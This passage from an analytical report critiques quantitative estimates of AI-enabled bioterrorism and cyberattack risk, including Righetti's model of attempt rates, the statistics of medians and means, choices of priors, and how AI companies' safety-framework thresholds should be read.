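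Only the survey gives a separate rate for doctorate holders. Righetti sets their rate ten times higher than the graduates' because they know such weapons are possible and have a better chance of making one. He also cites Ivins, the anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected. At 3 per million, the top of his range, doctorate holders would make 0.45 attempts a year, which is 13 or 14 in 30 years. The public record contains one disputed case at most, so that rate would require about a dozen unreported attempts.

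His reviewers disagreed even on whether education makes an attempt more likely. Four argued that people with technical degrees are less prone to radicalization, partly because they tend to do well financially, and two argued the opposite. Another rejected the idea that doctorate holders are 30 times more likely to try than people without science degrees.

### How long attempts last

All these rates count anyone who puts in a month of serious work. To estimate how long people keep going, Righetti looks at bomb plots, earlier biological plots and survey answers. As a rough check, he also looks at how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. He approximates the share still trying after a given number of months as one divided by that number, so about a third last three months and 8% last a year.

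Graduates who persist for at least six months account for 85% of the expected laboratory successes among graduates, according to the survey's median answers. Most attempts in the model are therefore brief and have only a small chance of success. Raising the cut-off for counting an attempt from one month to six would reduce the attempt rate to about a sixth, and the chance of success per attempt would have to rise about fivefold. Combining a one-month attempt rate with a success rate measured on people who worked for six months would greatly overstate the risk.

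This pattern could also help explain why his rates imply 85 attempts while the database contains only 13 individual plotters. Only about 14 of the 85 attempts would have lasted six months, so the two numbers are compatible if shorter attempts seldom become public. However, most of the 13 plotters were not trying to start an epidemic.

### Why the printed figures do not multiply

Multiplying Righetti's published 0.15% by his 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives 3,750 deaths a year, not his estimate of 2,000. The figures don't match because the 2.5 million is roughly a mean, whereas the 0.15% and the 2,000 are medians from 100,000 random simulations. His range for deaths per epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. If deaths follow a lognormal distribution with that range, the median is 1 million and the mean about 2.7 million. For independent lognormal quantities, multiplying the medians gives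 the median of the product and multiplying the means gives its mean, but multiplying a median by a mean gives neither.

A separate mismatch arises from adding up medians. His median yearly chances of an attack are 0.35% for doctorate holders, 0.1% for graduates and 0.05% for everyone else, which sum to 0.5%, but he gives 1% for the three groups together. In a skewed distribution the high values lie far above the median, and with three groups it is more likely that at least one value is high. The median of the total is therefore higher than the sum of the medians.

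The 0.16% from the first table is close to his 0.15% partly by luck. Some of his central values are above the middle of their ranges, which raises the simple product, and adding medians lowers it by about as much.

There are also inconsistencies unrelated to the statistics. The summary table labels O as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but O is the share who succeed. The table also gives 33% for graduates, while the detailed tables give 26%. The GovAI web page for Righetti's report has annual epidemic risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths valued at $120 billion. The report has the risk rising from 0.15% to 1.05%, with 12,000 additional deaths valued at $100 billion. The web page values each death at $12 million, and the report uses $8.75 million. Anyone quoting the estimate should say which version they used.

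### What drives the spread

Righetti's baseline estimate of 2,000 deaths a year has a 90% range of 146 to 35,000, and his AI-scenario estimate of 14,000 has a range of about 1,200 to 305,000. He attributes the width mainly to uncertainty about the attempt rate among people with biology doctorates and the severity of the worst epidemics.

A rough calculation from his ranges supports this. If the factors are independent and lognormal, their variances on the logarithmic scale add. For doctorate holders, the attempt rate and the deaths per epidemic each have a hundredfold range. The number of people and the chance of laboratory success each have a tenfold range, and the other two factors have much narrower ones. The attempt rate and the deaths per epidemic therefore each contribute about 38% of the variance, and the other four factors together contribute less than a quarter. Laboratory trials,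 which AI companies and governments are funding, would narrow only the range for laboratory success, one of the smaller contributors.

The published range may still be too narrow. The chance of an attack by a doctorate holder has a 300-fold range, but the combined chance for all three groups has only an 80-fold range. The combined range is narrower only if the errors in the three rates are independent, so that a high value for one group tends to offset a low value for another. But the most likely error, attempts missing from the public record, would affect every group. If all three rates were wrong by the same unknown factor, which has a hundredfold range, the combined range would be more than a hundredfold.

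### What the reviewers changed

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025, each spending about five hours on it. Their median estimates put the risk of an epidemic at 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% in the AI scenario, with deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. The median superforecaster put the attempt rate among science graduates at 0.01 to 1 per million, a range about three times higher than Righetti's.

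This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning and estimates before giving their own. Even so, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap with those of others. The group medians can also mislead, because the median for each quantity may come from a different person. For the six experts, the median risk of an epidemic rises from 0.2% to 0.6% in the AI scenario, while median deaths rise only from 5,000 to 7,000, but perhaps no single expert held both views.

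### Why the attempt rate doubles

Righetti doubles the attempt rates in the AI scenario, raising the rate for science graduates from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. He reasons that someone who expects to need three months for a 20% chance of success is more likely to start than someone who expects to need a year for a 1% chance. He has no data on the size of this effect and suggests that future work could model it formally.

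Doubling attempts is a mild response to an elevenfold rise in the graduates' chance of laboratory success. If attempts in every group rose in proportion to the chance of success, the epidemic risk would be more than thirty times the baseline, instead of seven times. If attempts did not rise, it would be four to five times the baseline. How attackers respond therefore matters about as much as any other assumption in the scenario. Righetti's own simulations also show this. Raising the graduates' attempt rate alone to one per million leaves expected deaths below 33,000 a year, and raising their laboratory success alone to 10% leaves them below 10,000. Raising both gives more than 100,000.

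Three reviewers considered raising the attempt rates for the AI scenario but decided against it; one called the increase too speculative. Another reviewer expected the largest increase among science graduates. Doubling the rates is a reasonable middle position, but an estimate that depends this much on attackers' reactions should include results for at least one weaker and one stronger reaction.

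### Counting cyberattackers

The nine models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* split the attempt rate into two factors, the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. This separates two ways AI might raise the rate, by letting more people attack or by letting the same people attack more often. In an invented example, 20 criminal groups that each launch five attacks a year make 100 attempts a year. If AI brings in 20 more groups and automates enough work for each of the 40 to attack ten times a year, the total rises to 400.

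The starting rates come from past cases and from security firms' and governments' intelligence on known attackers. One specialist reviewed each model. To estimate how AI would change these rates, nine cybersecurity experts gave figures for one model, discussed their differences and then estimated again. For the other models, the team relied mainly on language models acting as experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

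The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack than about the chances of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. A 40% chance of success can rise at most 2.5-fold, but one expert might expect twice as many attacks and another a hundred times as many. The disagreement also grew when the experts had to imagine more capable AI systems.

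This uncertainty does carry through to the result, because the team fitted a distribution to each expert's answers, drew random values for every factor, multiplied them and then combined the experts' results. But the language models gave narrower ranges than the humans, and lower estimates for the quantities on which the humans disagreed most. The uncertainty about attempts is therefore probably understated in the risk models that had no human panel. The team recommends against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

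Murray and colleagues, who set out the method behind these models, point out that a forecast of tenfold damage can be checked against yearly damage figures. This works because cyberattacks happen all the time. Righetti's forecast is almost impossible to check in the same way, because ten years without an epidemic would be likely whether or not the forecast was right. The chance is 90% at his 1.05% a year and 98.5% at the baseline.

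One of the Righetti collaborations that Murray and colleagues cite estimates the risk from AI-enabled computer worms, programs that spread between machines on their own. Worm attacks have happened, but they are hard to count. WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world within two months of each other in 2017, and both exploited the same leaked Windows flaw. Western governments blamed North Korea for the first and Russia for the second. An analyst could count them as two events, as one cluster, or as none if the question is about non-state attackers.

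### When attacks start to pay

A critic of the cyber models has objected that the number of attacks changes sharply with profit. Suppose that an attack costs a criminal $10,000 and pays $500,000 if it works. With a 1% chance of success, the average return is $5,000 and the criminal loses money. With a 3% chance, the average return is $15,000, so the attack becomes profitable and more criminals have a reason to try it. Harm triples if the number of attempts stays the same, but rises thirtyfold if attempts also increase tenfold. The critic adds that this growth would eventually slow, since defenders spend more as losses mount and the easiest targets run out. In his view, experts who estimate total damage directly can take all this into account, while a chain of separate estimates leaves it out.

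The modellers acknowledge that their models are static and treat all the factors as independent. Linking the number of attacks to the profit would require asking experts for more quantities that are also hard to estimate. In defence of asking about each factor separately, they argue that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, that a total figure would not show which factor causes the risk, and that experts asked for a total may each have a different scenario in mind. The critic replies that agreement on narrow questions is worth little if the same experts disagree about the total, because they are then disagreeing with how someone else's model combines the factors.

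The critic is right about criminals, because a small increase in the chance of success can make an unprofitable attack profitable. The modellers' plan to collect both kinds of estimate and compare them is a sensible response, since a large gap would show that the chain is missing something. The objection is weaker for people who want to start an epidemic, because they have no break-even point and their numbers are limited by how few people want to kill strangers on that scale. This makes a gradual response like Righetti's more plausible, but it doesn't support the exact factor of two.

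### Estimates that leave the rate out

AI companies mostly avoid estimating attempt rates. Murray and colleagues found that the companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what an AI system can do, not for the harm that would result. A company can therefore test whether its system helps a novice make a weapon without estimating how many novices are trying. OpenAI's framework does define severe harm, as thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the definition doesn't include a frequency, so Righetti had to supply the attempt rates himself before he could compare his scenario with it.

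Some researchers include the attempt rate in a probability of harm. Murray and colleagues describe a method that multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm. This works for rare attacks but not for common ones, because once misuse is nearly certain, its probability stays close to 1 whether there is one attempt or a thousand. They also describe an approach that uses more than 12,000 real incidents to measure how much AI cuts the cost of the hardest steps in a cyberattack. Costs are easier to measure than intentions, but turning a lower cost into a number of attacks again requires accounting for profit.

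A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Murray and colleagues cite several that attach probabilities to their claims, including work by Clymer and colleagues. They warn that a confident conclusion requires extreme confidence in every claim. If an argument rests on ten independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 90%. A claim about how often people attempt an attack could hardly be 99% certain, given the hundredfold ranges in Righetti's model.

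How strong a company's safeguards have to be also depends on the attempt rate. Suppose a regulator allows an AI system to add no more than 1,000 expected deaths a year, and safeguards work by blocking a share of the harmful help. At Righetti's estimate of 12,000 additional deaths, the safeguards would have to block 92% of that help. They would have to block only 17% if his attempt rates are ten times too high, but 99.2% if the rates are ten times too low. All three cases lie within his ranges for the attempt rate, so the regulator can't determine whether the safeguards are good enough from safeguard tests alone.

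## Comparing the methods in one risk calculation and reporting the result

To see how much the choice of method matters, an analyst can fix every other number in a risk estimate and change only the rate. The calculation here starts from the running example, in which no non-state attacker has released a contagious pathogen in 50 years. It takes two figures from Righetti's model. AI multiplies the yearly harm by seven, and a completed attack kills 500,000 people on average, because a release has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic and an epidemic kills 2.5 million. The deaths that AI adds each year are then

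added deaths = rate × (7 − 1) × 500,000 = rate × 3,000,000

The results illustrate how much the calculation depends on the attempt rate and are not a forecast. Righetti derived the sevenfold rise for lone attackers and groups of up to five, but the running example counts all non-state attackers.

### Added deaths under each method

Each rate in the table is for completed attacks. The pooling row uses the invented record of four attacks from the comparison of weapon types, but splits biological weapons into contagious and non-contagious. The record then has four attacks in 250 type-years, or 0.016 per type-year, so with a shape of 1 the gamma distribution has b = 1/0.016 = 62.5. In the discounted rows, the 50 years count as ten.

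| Method | Completed attacks per year | Added deaths per year | Value at $8.75 million a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-of-three bound | 3/50 = 0.06 | 180,000 | $1.6 trillion |
| Uniform prior, mean | 1/50 = 0.02 | 60,000 | $525 billion |
| Jeffreys prior, mean | 0.5/50 = 0.01 | 30,000 | $263 billion |
| Partial pooling, shape 1 | 1/(62.5 + 50) = 0.0089 | 27,000 | $233 billion |
| Jeffreys prior, median | 0.227/50 = 0.0045 | 14,000 | $119 billion |
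| Constrained prior with mean 0.11% | 0.5/(450 + 50) = 0.001 | 3,000 | $26 billion |
| Uniform prior, mean, discounted | 1/10 = 0.1 | 300,000 | $2.6 trillion |
| Jeffreys prior, mean, discounted | 0.5/10 = 0.05 | 150,000 | $1.3 trillion |
| Constrained prior, discounted | 0.5/(450 + 10) = 0.0011 | 3,300 | $29 billion |

Without discounting, the rule-of-three bound gives 60 times as many added deaths as the constrained prior, though both start from the same empty record. Comparing the means is fairer, since a bound is not an estimate, but they still differ 20-fold. The only other input that could matter as much is deaths per epidemic, for which Righetti gives a hundredfold range. He puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 10% to 40%, which could at most double or halve every row. If AI drew in no new attackers, the sevenfold rise would be about 4.6-fold and every row would fall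 by 40%.

Discounting the record multiplies the estimates from the two default priors by five but raises the estimate from the constrained prior by only 9%. The discount also has to account for changes other than AI, such as growth in the number of people with laboratory training. An analyst who discounts the old years because AI has arrived, and then multiplies by seven, counts AI's effect twice.

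The moderate-looking figure in the pooling row depends on how alike the weapon types are assumed to be. A shape parameter of 0.3 gives 13,000 added deaths, and a shape parameter of 5 gives 41,000. If the analyst judges a contagious release to be a tenth as likely as each of the other types, and keeps the expected total at four attacks in 50 years, the figure drops to 5,300.

The constrained prior gives the lowest figures, but they are only as reliable as its assumed mean of 0.11% a year. The survey forecast of a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic suggests a higher mean. If two-thirds of that risk is deliberate and a fifth of releases become epidemics, the implied rate is 1% a year, nine times the 0.11%. A constrained prior with that mean has b = 50, and after 50 years without a release it gives 0.5/(50 + 50) = 0.005 a year, or 15,000 added deaths. That update is questionable because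 people who made a forecast in 2025 already knew that nobody had released a contagious pathogen, so it counts the same 50 years twice. Without the update, the 1% rate gives 30,000 added deaths.

### Which results cross a threshold

At $8.75 million a death, Righetti's $100 billion threshold equals about 11,400 added deaths a year. Reaching it would take 0.0038 completed attacks a year, or about one every 260 years. Every row in the table exceeds the threshold except the two that use the constrained prior. Two analysts who agree completely about what AI can do could therefore disagree about whether the harm is severe, because they chose different priors.

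The threshold for catastrophic harm is also open to interpretation. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars". The December 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the same dollar amount for catastrophic risk but referred to "many individuals" instead of thousands.

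OpenAI may soon change the wording again. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company thought the framework no longer fit the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to a new model. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no replacement between 7 October and 9 November 2026, so the 2025 definition is probably still in force.

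"Hundreds of billions" suggests at least $200 billion. At $200 billion, the Jeffreys mean and the pooled estimate still cross the threshold, but the Jeffreys median doesn't.

The term "economic damage" is a bigger problem, because the $8.75 million is the value that US government guidance places on preventing a death, not a loss of income or output. In his appendix, Righetti estimates the economic losses from a pandemic at about $0.57 million per death. If only those losses count, reaching $100 billion would take about 175,000 added deaths a year, and only the rule-of-three bound and the discounted uniform prior give that many. Righetti also considers lower values for a life defensible in a global estimate, and lists some from $1.3 million to $7 million. At $3 million a death, the Jeffreys mean comes to $90 billion, which is short of the $100 billion.

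The part of the definition about deaths leads to the opposite conclusion, because every row has at least 3,000 added deaths a year and would count as "thousands". Also, if the definition describes the size of a single event, an epidemic with 10,000 deaths qualifies however unlikely it is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". This wording includes likelihood but sets no numerical threshold, so an analyst who estimates one release in 1,000 years would still have to decide whether the risk is material.

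The next table gives the rate of completed attacks at which each reading of the threshold changes the answer.

| Threshold for the added harm | Added deaths per year | Rate of completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths a year | 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 years |
| $100 billion, at $8.75 million a death | 11,400 | 1 in 260 years |
| $200 billion, at $8.75 million a death | 22,900 | 1 in 130 years |
| $100 billion, at $3 million a death | 33,300 | 1 in 90 years |
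| $100 billion in economic losses alone | 175,000 | 1 in 17 years |

Researchers who study AI companies' safety policies have asked for thresholds that would settle such questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 4% for setting a risk tolerance. That developer's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", the kind of quantity in the tables here, but gives no number. The paper calls for companies to state the most risk they will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too imprecise for regulators to enforce consistently.

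According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. If a government applied the same limits to each person's yearly risk of dying in an epidemic that AI had made possible, they would equal 820,000 and 8,200 deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion. The two constrained-prior rows would be broadly acceptable, and all the others would fall between the limits. The government would first have to decide whether a "plant" means one AI system, one company or the whole industry.

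Numerical limits on risk would make disagreements about the attempt rate more visible but wouldn't resolve them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that companies' capability thresholds often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape, which includes how many people are attempting attacks. But expected deaths depend on the attempt rate, so whoever enforces a limit on them needs an agreed way to estimate it.

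### Why the mean outruns the median

Righetti's central values imply 0.0079 releases a year, which would add about 24,000 deaths in this calculation. That is twice the 12,000 he publishes, mainly because his figure is the difference between two medians. Such a difference is generally neither the mean nor the median of the increase, whereas the difference between two means is the mean increase.

For a lognormal distribution, the gap between mean and median depends only on how uncertain the analyst is. Let W be the top of the 90% range divided by the bottom. Then

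σ = ln(W)/3.29

mean/median = exp(σ²/2)

With a hundredfold range, σ is 4.61/3.29 = 1.40, and the mean is exp(0.98), or 2.7, times the median.

| Width of the 90% range | Mean divided by median | Chance that the true value is above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1.3 | 36% |
| Hundredfold | 2.7 | 24% |
| Thousandfold | 9 | 15% |
| Ten-thousandfold | 50 | 8% |

The median stays the same as the range widens, while the mean rises quickly. An analyst who becomes less sure about a rate, without changing the central guess, must therefore expect more deaths. For the same reason, a small discrepancy in a published range can change the mean substantially. Righetti's appendix gives a rate of one attempt per billion people a year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. He describes that range both as three orders of magnitude and as 100-fold. The printed ends differ by a factor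 of 100, so the mean is about 2.7 times the median. If he meant a thousandfold range, the mean would be nine times the median.

The same formula gives a rough mean for his headline results. His 90% range for deaths in the AI scenario, about 1,200 to 305,000 a year, spans a factor of roughly 250, so the mean is about four times the median. Applied to both his scenarios, the formula gives a mean increase of about 50,000 to 70,000 deaths a year, depending on whether the analyst starts from his published medians or from the middle of his ranges. That increase is worth $430 billion to $610 billion, compared with about $100 billion for the published 12,000 deaths under the same assumptions.

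Means also have a weakness, because they depend on the part of the distribution that the analyst knows least about. Righetti warned his reviewers that a lognormal distribution for deaths with a range from 100,000 to 10 million has a mean of 2.7 million, but that cutting it off at 10 million lowers the mean to 1.7 million. The cut removes only the top 5% of the distribution, though that 5% supplied about 40% of the mean.

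Even a short list of outcomes can be hard to average by eye. Another of Righetti's examples gives a 50% chance of 10,000 deaths, 40% of 100,000 and 10% of 10 million. His instructions give the average as 1.4 million, with two-thirds of it from the worst outcome. The correct average is about 1.05 million, with 96% of it from the worst outcome.

Readers therefore need to know how much of a mean comes from the highest rates. If the top 5% of the range supplies half of the mean, it is most useful to debate whether rates that high are possible, and the median will not help settle that.

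### The rate at which a decision flips

Officials usually have to choose whether to pay for a particular safeguard, so a more direct test than a severity threshold is the rate at which that choice would change. Suppose a safeguard would block 90% of the harm that AI adds. It is worth its cost if the rate is above

cost per year / (0.9 × 3,000,000 × $8.75 million)

A safeguard that costs $5 billion a year is worth buying if completed attacks happen more often than about once in 4,700 years. All the rates in the first table are higher than that, so analysts who disagree about the prior can still agree on the purchase. A safeguard that costs $50 billion a year is worth buying only if completed attacks happen more often than about once in 470 years. The constrained prior gives a rate below that threshold and the other methods give rates above it, so officials have to decide which prior to believe.

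An analyst can also calculate the probability that the true rate is above the flipping point. For the $100 billion line, with the record at full weight, that probability is 83% under the uniform prior, 54% under Jeffreys and 5% under the constrained prior. These figures show how close the decision is, but they can't replace the mean, because a 5% chance of a very high rate may be enough to justify a safeguard, while a 54% chance of a rate just above the line may not be.

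Few people have an intuition about completed attacks, so the flipping point is easier to judge in attempts. Righetti's central values imply that about 0.3% of attempts reach a release. At that rate, the harm crosses the $100 billion line at about 1.3 attempts a year. If one attempt in 20 reached a release, it would cross the line at one attempt every 13 years. The publicly known rate of 0.41 individual plotters a year falls between these two rates, so whether the harm crosses the line depends on how many plots the record misses and how often plotters succeed.

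### Reporting the result

A reader should be able to change the rate and redo the conclusion. The following procedure makes that possible.

1. State the definition, the period and the count, along with the count under a looser definition. For the running example, the main count is zero in 50 years, and the looser one, which includes Aum Shinrikyo's campaign, is one. One event gives a Jeffreys mean of 1.5/50 = 0.03 a year. If one such campaign in ten would release a contagious pathogen, the rate is 0.003, which adds 9,000 deaths a year, worth $79 billion. That is below the $100 billion line, although the main count with the same prior was above it.

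2. Give the result under at least two priors, one of them informative, and explain where the informative prior's mean comes from. If it comes from experts, say whether they already knew about the years without an attack. Show the rule-of-three bound too, but label it as a ceiling, so that nobody multiplies it by the deaths per attack and quotes the product as an expected loss.

3. Report the mean and the median of the rate, with a 90% range, and do the same for the final harm figure. Say where the distribution stops, if it does, and how much of the mean comes from its top 5%. Never subtract or multiply medians to get an expected number of deaths.

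4. Give the rate at which the decision would flip, both as completed attacks and as attempts, and state the assumptions that link the two. If the decision depends on a published threshold, quote its wording and date, because a reading in deaths and a reading in dollars can put the flipping point more than a hundredfold apart.

5. List the conclusions that hold at any rate. A safeguard that blocks 90% of AI's help removes 90% of the added deaths in every row of the table. Comparisons between AI capabilities can also hold. Righetti has a second scenario in which AI also helps to identify dangerous viruses, raising the chance that a release becomes an epidemic to 30% and the deaths per epidemic to 10 million. Each release then kills 3 million people on average, six times as many as before, whatever the number of attackers. The sevenfold rise holds at any rate only if the analyst has misjudged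 the rates for all groups of attackers by the same factor. It is also an estimate in its own right. Survey respondents whom Righetti cites put the rise for a comparable scenario at about 0.3% to 2% a year, close to sevenfold, while the median risk among his six expert reviewers only tripled, which would cut the added deaths in every row to a third.
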